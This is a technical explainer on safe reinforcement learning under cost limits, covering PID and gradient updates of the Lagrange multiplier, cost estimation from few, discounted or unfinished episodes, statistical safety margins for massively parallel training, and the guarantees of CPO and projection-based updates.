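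To a first approximation, the swings in this model die out at the rate η_π·a/2, which doesn't depend on λ's step size η. Their frequency is c√(η·η_π), so raising η makes the swings quicker without making them last longer.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the running total and added two terms that respond faster. The result is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, which is among the most common devices in control engineering:

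$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big]_+$$

$$\Delta=J_C-d,\qquad I\leftarrow[I+\Delta]_+,\qquad \partial=\big[J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}}\big]_+$$

The *integral* term K_I·I is the old rule with K_I in place of η, and it is the only term left when K_P and K_D are zero. PID control still needs it because the other two terms are zero when the cost stays at the limit, so without it λ would drop to zero.

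The *proportional* term K_P·Δ depends only on the present excess. It raises λ as soon as the cost goes over the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost goes under.

The *derivative* term K_D·∂ responds to a rise in cost since an earlier measurement, even if the cost is still below the limit. A falling cost does not reduce the penalty through this term, because the bracket removes negative values.

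The next table applies the formula to an invented sequence of costs, with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.02. In real training, λ would also affect the cost.

| Update | Cost | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
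| 5 | 25 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The integral term alone is highest at updates 4 and 5, when the cost is already falling. With all three terms, λ peaks at the same time as the cost, at update 3, and then falls with it.

Stooke and colleagues showed mathematically that the proportional term adds damping. In Baelde's simplified loop, this term has the same effect as increasing a to a + K_P·c², which raises the ratio of step sizes at which oscillation begins. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) compares the correction to a brake, because it slows the growth of λ when violations are shrinking.

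The original experiments supported the idea. On the button task with the four-legged robot, a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. Stooke and colleagues also tested a wide range of K_I on a harder navigation task. Without a proportional term, raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered the reward. This may be because λ jumped between extremes, as it did on the button task at K_I = 0.1, and kept the agent from working on its reward steadily. With a proportional term, λ was steadier and reward stayed high for values of K_I below 0.1. Across four tasks, the term also reduced the total cost above the limit during training, a sum in which policies under the limit did not offset those over it. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task.

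Stooke and colleagues tuned their controllers by hand and averaged four runs for each setting. They also had to smooth the proportional and derivative terms, because cost estimates are noisy and a derivative amplifies noise. Their derivative term compared costs fifteen updates apart.

Later results are less consistent. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). PID also has more settings to tune, which *CSPO* (2026) mentions as a drawback. *LOCU* (2026) tested several sets of coefficients and found that the results remained sensitive to them.

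Baelde tested an environment that changes in a regular cycle, as prices and traffic do over a day in online advertising. At one strength of this cycle, λ went into a sustained oscillation in 29 of 50 runs with the ordinary rule and in 2 of 50 with PID. However, PID prevented less than half of the reward loss that the cycle caused under the ordinary rule.

### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers over 2,480 runs

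Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026) ran the largest comparison of these rules. They used eight tasks, four with navigation and four with speed limits. On each task they swept 25 fixed values of λ and tested three ways of choosing λ at two cost limits: the ordinary gradient rule, PID, and the fixed λ that had done best for that limit in the sweep. They trained each policy for 35 million steps and used ten seeds per setting, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

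Their results table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training for sixteen pairs of task and limit. Below is a count of the pairs in which that average was over the limit.

| Rule for λ | Pairs over the limit, of 16 | Pairs more than 5% over | Largest relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 27.8 with a limit of 25 |
| PID | 7 | 6 | 27.5 with a limit of 10 |
| Best fixed λ | 7 | 5 | 506 with a limit of 400 |

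The gradient rule performed better, and its misses were small. But sixteen pairs from eight tasks are not much evidence for a ranking, and a method that undershoots the limit gives up reward. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, PID far exceeded the limit and earned a reward of 22.3, while the gradient rule stayed within it and earned 6.6.

Costs also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. On the half-cheetah task with a limit of 25, PID had a mean cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3. On PointButton1 at the same limit, its mean was 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so several of the ten runs very probably ended over the limit, although PID is marked as compliant on that task in the table. Spoor and colleagues note that individual runs can violate the constraint even when a method's average is good, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter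 limit than the one they need.

The study is a weak test of PID because the version it tested was close to a very slow integral controller. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term. At that setting, an excess of 10 adds just 0.001 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used K_P between 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments, so even with costs scaled down by a factor of ten, their proportional response was hundreds of times stronger. The integral term in Spoor and colleagues' study was also slow. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so a constant excess of 10 would raise λ by only 1.75 over the entire run. The gradient rule had a nominal step size of 0.035, which is 350 times K_I.

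Results on HASARD, a benchmark whose agents observe first-person images, favour PID. Yu and colleagues list archived results for six tasks at three difficulty levels. The average cost was over budget in 15 of the 18 cases with the ordinary Lagrangian rule and in 9 with PID. PID never exceeded the budget by more than 5%, and it earned more reward than the ordinary rule in all 18 cases.

Yu and colleagues also propose a rule that computes a fresh λ from each batch of episodes instead of adding to the old one. The calculation gives extra weight to episodes with a high folded reward, and it can make λ positive while the average cost is still under the limit. If all episodes cost the same, the penalty begins at half the limit. The rule cut the share of updates over the limit from 38.7% to 6.7% on the ant task and from 41.7% to 13.0% on the walker. λ moved about ten times as much per update as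 under the ordinary rule, so a steady cost doesn't require a steady λ. Some of the gain comes from penalising early, but probably not all of it, because a variant with a fixed reference point at half the limit was still over the limit in 24.8% of updates on the ant task.

### Prices that rise too slowly or start too high

Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments separate how fast λ changes from how good the agent's cost estimates are. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents mostly on episodes that a learned simulator generates. It updates λ from the cost of real episodes, because the simulator underestimated the real cost in 17 of the 18 runs they checked. They rescale the reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so λ = 1 gives the two equal weight.

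In one task, two agents jointly controlled a half-cheetah with a speed limit. The cost limit was tight, at 5 per episode, and training lasted a million steps.

| Rule for λ | Average cost at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, starting near 0 | 18.2 | 1,974 |
| Learned, with a step ten times as large | 4.6 | 1,481 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 4.0 | 2,266 |
| PID with K_P = 1 | 6.1 | 2,077 |
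| Fixed at 1, two sets of runs | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1,954 and 1,985 |
| Fixed at 0 | 474 | 2,683 |

With the learned λ, cost was 3.6 times the limit because λ rose too slowly. Each finished episode changes λ by 0.00004 times the episode's excess cost, so an episode that costs 18 instead of 5 raises λ by about 0.0005. A million steps contain only about a thousand episodes, so even if every episode had this excess, λ would reach only about 0.5 by the end of training. A fixed λ of 1 met the tight limit in all six runs at about the same reward, so the cost estimates were good enough for that limit.

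The tenfold step also met the limit, with 25% less reward, although its average cost was still too high at 800,000 and 900,000 training steps. Under a looser limit of 25, which the slow λ already met, the larger step had no benefit and reduced the reward by 55%. Each of these averages comes from three runs that varied widely. When λ started at 1, for instance, one of the three runs ended over the limit of 5.

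With a slow λ, the cost can also exceed the limit in the middle of training and still end below it. In another task, two agents controlled a simulated ant with a limit of 25. For roughly the first 400,000 steps, the ant was too slow to incur any cost, and λ stayed at zero. As the ant learned to run, the average cost climbed to 53 at 700,000 steps and 83 at 800,000, then fell to 17 at the end. The excess over the limit added up to roughly 14,500, without subtracting anything for episodes below the limit. The long-run bound doesn't rule this out. λ stayed below 1.1, so over a thousand episodes the bound allows an average excess of up to 1.1/(0.00004 × 1,000) = 27.5 per episode, which is more than the limit itself.

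Not every run oscillates. In the runs with a limit of 25, Shmueli and Shperberg saw λ either rise after an overshoot and then settle, or stay at zero where the constraint never mattered.

The opposite failure appeared in the strategy game StarCraft, where eight allied soldiers fought eight enemies. Each lost soldier had a cost of 1, and the limit was zero. Surviving allies normally also counted as lost if an episode ended with enemies still alive, to keep the agents from hiding. With no penalty, the team lost 5.3 soldiers on average and won 63% of its battles. With λ fixed at 1, it lost 1.8 and won 97%. With the learned λ, which reached 0.54, it lost 2.1 and won 95%.

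With λ fixed at 5, the agents learned to avoid combat. They let time run out in nearly every episode, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8. PID failed in the same way. Its proportional gain, K_P = 1, came from the robot tasks. In this game, a single episode with a cost of 8 added 8 to λ. λ passed 8 within the first 600 steps, before the agents had learned to fight.

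## What goes wrong when cost is estimated from few or unfinished episodes?

Every rule for updating λ compares the cost limit with a measured average cost. In the two-route example the measurement was exact, but in real training it often comes from a few dozen episodes, and sometimes from episodes that haven't finished. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such errors matter more for cost than for reward. Inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly, but the λ update compares cost with an absolute threshold. If a policy's average cost is 30 but is estimated at 20, the policy appears to meet a limit of 25, and λ falls when it should rise.

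### Too few episodes

A policy that incurs a cost of 300 in one episode in ten and nothing in the others has an expected cost of 30, above the limit of 25. The example run in OmniSafe's tutorial collects 20,000 steps per update, or twenty episodes of 1,000 steps. The number of costly episodes varies from batch to batch, and λ varies with it.

| Costly episodes in the batch | Share of batches | Measured average cost | Change in λ |
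|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | −25η |
| 1 | 27% | 15 | −10η |
| 2 | 29% | 30 | +5η |
| 3 or more | 32% | 45 or more | +20η or more |

The first two rows add up to 39%, so the policy appears to comply in about two updates out of five, and λ moves the wrong way. The opposite mistake is just as common. A policy that costs 300 in one episode out of fifteen has an expected cost of 20, which is within the limit, but 39% of its batches contain at least two costly episodes and so have a measured average cost of 30 or more.

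These errors cancel in the long run. Weighted by how often each row occurs, the average change in λ is +5η, which is correct for a policy that is 5 over the limit. But the policy adapts to each value of λ, so several batches in a row that happen to have low cost can lower the penalty long enough for the policy to become more dangerous.

Increasing the batch size reduces the share of misleading batches only slowly. With the thirty episodes per update that Ray and colleagues used, the share is 41%, slightly higher than with twenty, because two costly episodes produce an average of 20 in a batch of thirty and 30 in a batch of twenty. The share is 32% with 100 episodes and about 4% with 1,000. A thousand episodes take a million steps, which is a tenth of the training run in their experiments with the simpler robots.

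The problem gets worse when costs are rarer and larger. If the policy incurs a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes, its expected cost is still 30, but 54% of twenty-episode batches contain no cost.

A program can also average costs over earlier batches. OmniSafe's logger has an option to do this with a sliding window that carries over from one update to the next. With twenty episodes per update, a window of 100 episodes combines the costs of five successive policies. The estimate becomes less noisy but lags behind the current policy, and this lag is one cause of overshoot in λ.

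### A discounted cost under an undiscounted limit

The gap between the discounted cost that most critics learn and the plain total that the limit applies to can be large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size, and a cost 300 steps ahead for 5%. If a policy incurs a total cost of C evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted total from the start of the episode is:

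$$\frac{C}{1000}\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}\ \approx\ \frac{C}{1000}\times 100\ =\ \frac{C}{10}$$

A program that applies the limit of 25 to this discounted total therefore allows an undiscounted cost of 250, ten times the user's limit.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for converting the limit. For an episode of N steps with a limit of d, the discounted limit is:

$$d_\gamma=\frac{d}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}$$

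For 25 bad steps in 1,000, this comes to 2.5. The formula assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode and can be far off otherwise. A robot that spends its first 25 steps in a hazard and then drives safely has an undiscounted cost of exactly 25, but its discounted cost is 22, almost nine times the converted limit. A robot that drives safely for 400 steps and then spends 600 in a hazard has a discounted cost of 1.8, which is below the limit.

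Another solution is to drop discounting from the constraint. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) does this for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that builds the cost limit into each policy update. The paper describes discounted CPO as problematic when the cost limit is undiscounted, and derives a version that limits the average cost per step, along with a bound on the worst violation of that limit.

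PPO-Lagrangian avoids the tenfold error because OmniSafe's code updates λ from undiscounted episode cost totals. But its cost critic still discounts future costs, so delayed costs have little influence on the policy. If an action earns reward now and causes a hazard step 300 steps later, λ would have to be about twenty times as large to deter that action as it would if the hazard step followed immediately.

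### Episodes that stop before the task does

Training a critic also requires knowing what happens after the last recorded step. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. *Termination* depends on the state, for example when a robot falls over and no more reward is available. An episode can also end by *truncation* when it runs out of time, as at the time limit in Safety-Gymnasium.

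Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a critic should treat the two cases. They wrote their rule for reward, but it carries over to cost. After a step that costs c and leads to state s′, the critic V_C learns from this target:

$$y=\begin{cases}c & \text{if the task terminated}\\[2pt] c+\gamma\,V_C(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

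*Bootstrapping* means using the critic's own estimate for the missing future of a truncated episode. Without it, the target includes no cost after the cutoff, so states near the cutoff look safer than they are. Leaving out future reward in the same way makes those states look worse than they are.

Pardo and colleagues found that the rule made a large difference to reward. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and with bootstrapping at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

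When a time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues argue that the episode really ends there and that the agent has to observe the remaining time, because the same state leaves less time to accumulate reward or cost at step 990 than at step 10. A limit on cost per 1,000-step episode arguably makes the time limit part of the task, since hazards after step 1,000 don't count towards C. OmniSafe nevertheless bootstraps at time limits, so its cost critic includes costs after step 1,000. At γ = 0.99 this mainly affects the last few hundred steps, but it would matter much more without discounting. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, PPO often diverged at γ = 1 unless the agent could observe the remaining time.

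A rollout can also stop mid-episode because the batch is full. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for running these calculations on graphics processors, treats this as a third case. The critic again has to estimate the remaining cost, using the state where the recording stopped. Truncation requires more care because the next state in the batch already belongs to a new episode.

OmniSafe also bootstraps in the middle of an episode, but it counts only finished episodes in the average cost it uses to update λ. It also resets the task at the start of every rollout. If a user split 20,000 steps over 32 copies of a 1,000-step task, each copy would run for 625 steps and no episode would finish. There would then be no average, and the PPO-Lagrangian code stops with an error when the average is missing.

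### When the critic is too low

The shorter the rollout, the more its cost estimates depend on the critic. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0.05 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the discounted future cost is always 5. A ten-step rollout includes about 0.48 of that, and the other 90% comes from the critic's estimate for the final state. If that estimate is 20% too low, the target for the first state is 18% too low. In a 1,000-step rollout, the same error has almost no effect on the first state's target, because the final estimate has a weight of 0.00004.

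Cost critics tend to underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of the CPO and PID-Lagrangian critics with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks.

Their explanation is that the policy learns to choose actions with a low *estimated* cost, which favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Say two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each is independently estimated at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. Bootstrapping then passes this error back to earlier states.

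How much harm this does depends on how the estimate is used. If a critic underestimates cost by the same amount in every state, the error nearly cancels in the cost advantage, which compares an action's result with the critic's prediction. The policy goes wrong when the critic underestimates cost mainly in dangerous states. In the earlier example of a shortcut through a hazard, the reward advantage was 2 and the cost advantage was 3, and at λ = 1 the shortcut became less probable. If the critic's error halves the cost advantage to 1.5, the combined advantage is (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, and the shortcut becomes more probable.

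PPO-Lagrangian is partly protected against a critic that underestimates cost, because it updates λ from the costs of real episodes. If the real cost stays over the limit, λ keeps rising until the penalty is large enough to change the policy despite the underestimate, as long as the critic estimates a higher cost for unsafe actions than for safe ones. Methods that update λ from the critic's estimates lack this protection.

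Wu and colleagues studied one such method, SAC-Lag, which is *off-policy*, meaning that it also learns from the stored experience of earlier policies. They found that its critic severely underestimated cost compared with the average over 100 test episodes, and that the method complied poorly with the cost limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* also attributes the poor safety of most off-policy Lagrangian methods to this underestimation.

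Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, and to replace the single estimate with the critics' average plus k standard deviations. If five critics estimate 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, the average is 24, which is under a limit of 25. With k = 2 the estimate becomes 29.7, and the policy has to reduce its cost. The correction improved compliance in their tests, but the spread between critics isn't a reliable measure of error. All the critics are trained on the same data, so their estimates can be close together and still all be too low. A high k also rules out good policies that comply, so Wu and colleagues add a term that steadies learning near the limit, which brings the estimates closer together and shrinks the correction.

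Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states from the previous policy's experience and add an artificial cost to states that resemble them. They adjust this extra cost according to the critic's estimated error so that it doesn't become a large overestimate.

### Updates with no finished episode

Short rollouts have become attractive because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) examines how this affects cost limits. In its default setup, 2,000 copies each run for ten steps per update. The batch has 20,000 steps, as many as twenty full episodes, but a 1,000-step episode takes 100 updates to finish.

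If all copies start together, they also finish together, so new episode costs arrive only once every 100 updates, or five times in a training run of 500 updates. Between arrivals, the baseline in these experiments reuses the last available figure.

That figure is already out of date when it becomes available, because 100 successive policies chose the actions in those episodes. By the time the algorithm uses it, those actions are about 100 updates old on average. This is an extreme version of the delay that makes λ overshoot.

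Starting all 2,000 copies together also distorts the training data, because every batch covers the same ten-step slice of the episode in each copy. One update uses only steps 0 to 9, the next uses steps 10 to 19, and so on. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) found that networks forget what they learned about one part of the episode while they train on the others.

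Their solution, *staggered resets*, starts the copies at different points in the episode by running each one forward a different number of steps before training. In a small test task, ordinary PPO did worse as episodes became longer relative to rollouts, while PPO with staggered resets kept its performance. These experiments concerned only reward.

Lim and Yoo use the same idea to measure cost. They divide the 2,000 copies into 100 groups of twenty. When a rollout starts, the first group is at step 0 of its episode, the second at step 10, and the last at step 990. Each batch therefore covers the whole episode in ten-step pieces. The program averages the cost within each group and adds up the 100 averages. Without discounting, the estimate is:

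$$\hat J_C=\sum_{m=0}^{99}\ \frac{1}{20}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{group }m}\ \sum_{k=0}^{9}c_{e,\,10m+k}$$

Here c is the cost copy e incurs at the given step of its episode. If the robots average 0.3 steps in hazards in each ten-step piece, the reassembled episode has a cost of 30. The current policy chose every action in that episode, and every update has a new estimate.

Lim and Yoo tested this with CPO on a version of the PointGoal task with eight hazards and a cost limit of 25, using eight seeds. With ordinary resets, the average cost at the end of training was 55.5. With staggered resets and the reassembled cost, it was 27.1, and the reward was about the same (15.1 and 14.6). With a car-like robot, the same changes lowered the cost from 65.9 to 28.6.

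Staggered resets also give the policy and critics a better mix of training data, so the improvement in this comparison may not come entirely from the better cost estimate. With staggered resets, one group of twenty copies finishes its episodes at every update, so a run that used those finished episodes would separate the two effects.

### A margin for sampling error

The cost of 27.1 was still over the limit. Lim and Yoo therefore add a safety margin to the estimate, which has the same effect as lowering the limit. They calculate it with the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, a bound on how far the average of a sample can fall below the true average. It applies to any independent quantities that stay within a known range, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. For E copies, the margin is:

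$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}$$

The probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than β is at most δ. S is the standard deviation between copies, and R is the range. The program multiplies each copy's ten-step cost by 100 to put it on the scale of a full episode. The result can range from 0, if the robot stays out of hazards, to 1,000, if it spends all ten steps in one, so R = 1,000.

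As an illustration, assume that S = 150. This is roughly what one gets if the average cost is 25 and robots that enter a hazard stay there for the whole ten steps. With δ = 0.05:

| Copies | First term | Second term | Margin β | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 8,000 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 19.4 |

With 2,000 copies, the margin uses up more than half of the limit. Quadrupling the number of copies halves the first term and quarters the second.

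The formula is useless for ordinary training with full episodes. For the policy that incurs a cost of 300 in one episode in ten, the standard deviation of episode cost is 90. With twenty episodes and the same range, the margin would be 508, about twenty times the limit. Getting the margin below 5 would take around 5,300 episodes, or 5.3 million steps, for a single estimate.

### States reached under old policies

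The current policy chooses every action in a reassembled episode, but not the states where the pieces start. A robot at step 500, for example, got there under the previous fifty policies. If recent updates have changed the robot's route, the current policy might take it to quite different places by step 500.

Lim and Yoo correct for this by weighting the starting states. Suppose half of the robots at step 500 are near a hazard, but under the current policy three quarters of them would be. The robots near the hazard should have a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5. If the next ten steps cost 4 near the hazard and nothing elsewhere, the weights raise the average cost from 2 to 3.

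The true weights are unknown, so a network learns them. If the weights are right, running the current policy for ten steps from the weighted starting states of one piece should lead to states that match the weighted starting states of the next. The program trains a second network to expose mismatches and trains the first to reduce them. It limits each weight to between a third and three, then rescales the weights to average 1 within each group. The resulting correction, ε, includes its own allowance for sampling error, and the program sets ε to zero if it would lower the cost estimate.

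Lim and Yoo tested the margin and the correction separately and together on the Point robot's task. Each cell gives the average cost, then the reward.

| Copies | Neither | Correction ε only | Margin β only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.1, 14.6 | 25.8, 12.9 | 17.4, 9.6 | 13.9, 7.6 |
| 4,000 | 26.3, 17.3 | 27.1, 16.4 | 18.2, 12.7 | 20.0, 13.4 |
| 8,000 | 27.0, 21.2 | 27.0, 21.3 | 22.7, 18.7 | 21.2, 18.8 |
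| 16,000 | 25.7, 23.1 | 25.7, 23.1 | 21.9, 22.1 | 22.7, 22.3 |
| 32,000 | 25.1, 23.8 | 25.9, 24.4 | 23.2, 23.5 | 23.1, 23.4 |

Lim and Yoo acknowledge that most of the effect comes from the margin. The correction alone never brought the average cost under the limit. They suggest testing the correction on tasks where the states reached differ more from one policy to the next.

With 2,000 copies, the two together cut the reward by 48%, from 14.6 to 7.6, which is a large loss for removing an excess of 2. A fixed margin of a few units might have been enough, but nobody would have known in advance how large to make it. The loss of reward was 11% with 8,000 copies and under 2% with 32,000.

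More copies also worked better than longer rollouts. With both adjustments, a batch of 80,000 steps from 2,000 copies led to a cost of 16.4 and a reward of 16.4, while the same number of steps from 8,000 copies led to a cost of 21.2 and a reward of 18.8. The formula helps to explain this because it divides by the number of copies, not the number of steps.

Massively parallel training takes much less time, but conventional training with full episodes generally reached higher rewards for the same number of steps.

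### What passing the test guarantees

Lim and Yoo prove a theorem about the adjusted estimate. If it passes the test

$$\hat J_C+\beta+\varepsilon\ \le\ d$$

then the policy's expected cost is at most d, with a confidence of 1 − δ. More precisely, at δ = 0.05 a policy with an expected cost over the limit passes in at most 5% of batches. The theorem requires bounded costs, independent copies and data from every part of the episode. It also assumes that ε is at least as large as the error from old starting states. In practice, ε comes from learned weights that may be wrong, so the experiments don't fully satisfy this condition.

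The guarantee applies to one batch and the policy that collected it, so it doesn't cover the new policy that the update produces. Over 500 updates, a 5% error rate also allows many mistakes. The simplest way to be 95% confident in all 500 tests at once is to divide δ by 500. With the same assumed standard deviation of 150, the margin would then be 26.5 at 2,000 copies, which is more than the entire limit, and 10.4 at 8,000 copies. Some theoretical work on whole runs of learning uses margins that shrink as data accumulates.

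The margin doesn't account for errors in the critic either. Lim and Yoo also tried a version that estimates cost by averaging the critic's values over the batch instead of adding up recorded costs. Even with both adjustments, its average cost exceeded the limit in three of six combinations of robot and number of copies, while the version with recorded costs stayed within the limit in all six. Collecting more data shrinks the margin but doesn't necessarily remove the critic's bias.

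Finally, the theorem is about expected cost, so a policy can meet the limit even if it incurs a cost of 300 in one episode out of fifteen. The reassembled estimate also can't reveal such episodes, because each copy contributes only ten steps to a batch, which makes 300 hazard steps in one episode look the same as ten hazard steps in each of thirty episodes.

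## Can restricting each policy update keep the cost within the limit?

Lagrangian methods react to cost after a policy has incurred it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the cost of a changed policy and looks for the best change whose predicted cost is within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general method for neural network policies that guarantees the policy nearly meets the limit after every update. CPO can keep the average cost close to the limit, but at common settings its guarantee is so weak that any cost would satisfy it.

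### One CPO update

CPO makes its prediction from the current batch, without running the new policy. If π_k is the current policy and π a candidate, the predicted cost is:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)=J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

The average covers states that the *old* policy visited and actions that the *new* one would take there. The prediction is accurate only for small changes, because a very different policy would reach different states. CPO keeps changes small with a *trust region*. It requires the KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change, to average at most δ (usually 0.01) across states.

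Even this restricted problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO approximates it. Let x be the change in the network's weights, g the slope of reward with respect to the weights, b the slope of cost, and H the curvature of the KL divergence. CPO then solves:

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+b^\top x\le d,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x\le\delta$$

The solution has the form

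$$x=s\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

where s sets the length of the step. The vector g − λb is the slope of the folded reward, so CPO also puts a price on cost. But it calculates λ afresh for each update, so past violations don't accumulate in it as they do in the usual Lagrangian rule.

Take a policy with just two adjustable numbers and a trust region that allows steps of length 1. Reward rises by 4 per unit of the first number and by 3 per unit of the second. Cost rises by 10 per unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second. With a limit of 25, CPO takes these steps:

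| Current cost | Step | λ | Predicted cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 18 | +5 |
| 22 | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.31 | 25 | +4.1 |
| 31 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.63 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | none | 30 | −4 |

If the current policy's cost is 10, the best step for reward stays within the limit of 25, so CPO takes it. At 22, the same step would raise the cost to 30, so CPO mostly changes the second number instead. At 40, no step inside the trust region brings the cost down to 25, so CPO takes a *recovery step*, which lowers cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

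After calculating the step, CPO performs a *line search*. It tries the full step, then shorter ones, until one passes tests on the predicted cost and the KL divergence. Both are now computed without the linear and quadratic approximations. The tests reuse the old batch, so the new policy's real cost remains unknown until the next rollout.

In the two-route example, CPO with exact estimates would raise the probability of taking route A until the predicted cost reached 4. It would end up choosing the route by coin toss, a policy that no fixed λ reliably produces.

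### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected cost of the policy that an exact update produces:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the new policy's average cost advantage, positive or negative, in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the allowed excess is

$$\frac{0.1414\times 0.99\times 1}{0.0001}\approx 1{,}400$$

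against a customary limit of 25. The comparison is even worse than it looks, because J_C is a discounted cost in this theorem. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound therefore permits fourteen times more cost than any policy could incur.

The excess is so large because the proof assumes that every small change in behaviour leads to the worst possible change in the states visited. With a KL divergence of 0.01, at most about 7% of the probability can shift between actions, on average over states. The proof multiplies this fraction by 2γ/(1 − γ) = 198 to bound the distance between the old and new state distributions. The resulting bound is 14, but this distance can never exceed 2.

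A much smaller trust region would make the bound informative. For an allowed excess of 1, δ would need to be about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than usual. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost. If the first policy complies with the limit, this update never breaks it. They chose the trust region instead because the safer update might take very small steps. In their experiments, γ was 0.995, which raises the allowed excess to about 5,600 at ε = 1, while the limits were between 0.1 and 10.

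CPO did far better in those experiments than the bound guarantees. The simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest tasks. A Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier. With this baseline, the four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates, and its cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

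For most of these results, the program padded each step's cost with a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, as a safety margin. The plots comparing CPO with the baseline show this padded cost in every task but one. Without the padding, CPO slightly exceeded the true limit.

### From the theorem to the code

The theorem assumes exact quantities, but the program estimates the current cost, both slopes and the curvature H from one batch. An error in the cost slope b can leave a policy over its limit. In the two-number example, if the program estimates b as 20 instead of 10, it changes the first number of a policy with a cost of 31 by only −0.3. The predicted cost is 25, but the actual cost is 28. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with their more complex robots. Their first method of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated the slope and led to unsafe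 steps, so they gave less weight to costs further in the future.

CPO uses a critic's estimates of cost advantages to predict how a policy update will change the cost, so inaccurate estimates add further error to the prediction. The measured cost can also be out of date, as it was in Lim and Yoo's experiments with short rollouts.

The theorem also doesn't cover recovery steps, because it requires that some policy in the trust region have a predicted cost within the limit. If a run starts well over the limit, the theorem gives no bound on its cost until it recovers. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps don't always work well.

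### Projection, first-order updates and switching

Projection-based CPO (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the example, starting from a cost of 22, the reward step is (0.8, 0.6), and the projection shortens it to (0.3, 0.6). The predicted cost is 25, as with CPO, but reward rises by 3.0 instead of CPO's 4.1. PCPO needs no separate recovery step. From a cost of 40, it would project to (−1.5, 0.6) and predict a cost of 25 after a single update. That step has a length of 1.6, which is outside the trust region, so the prediction is less reliable.

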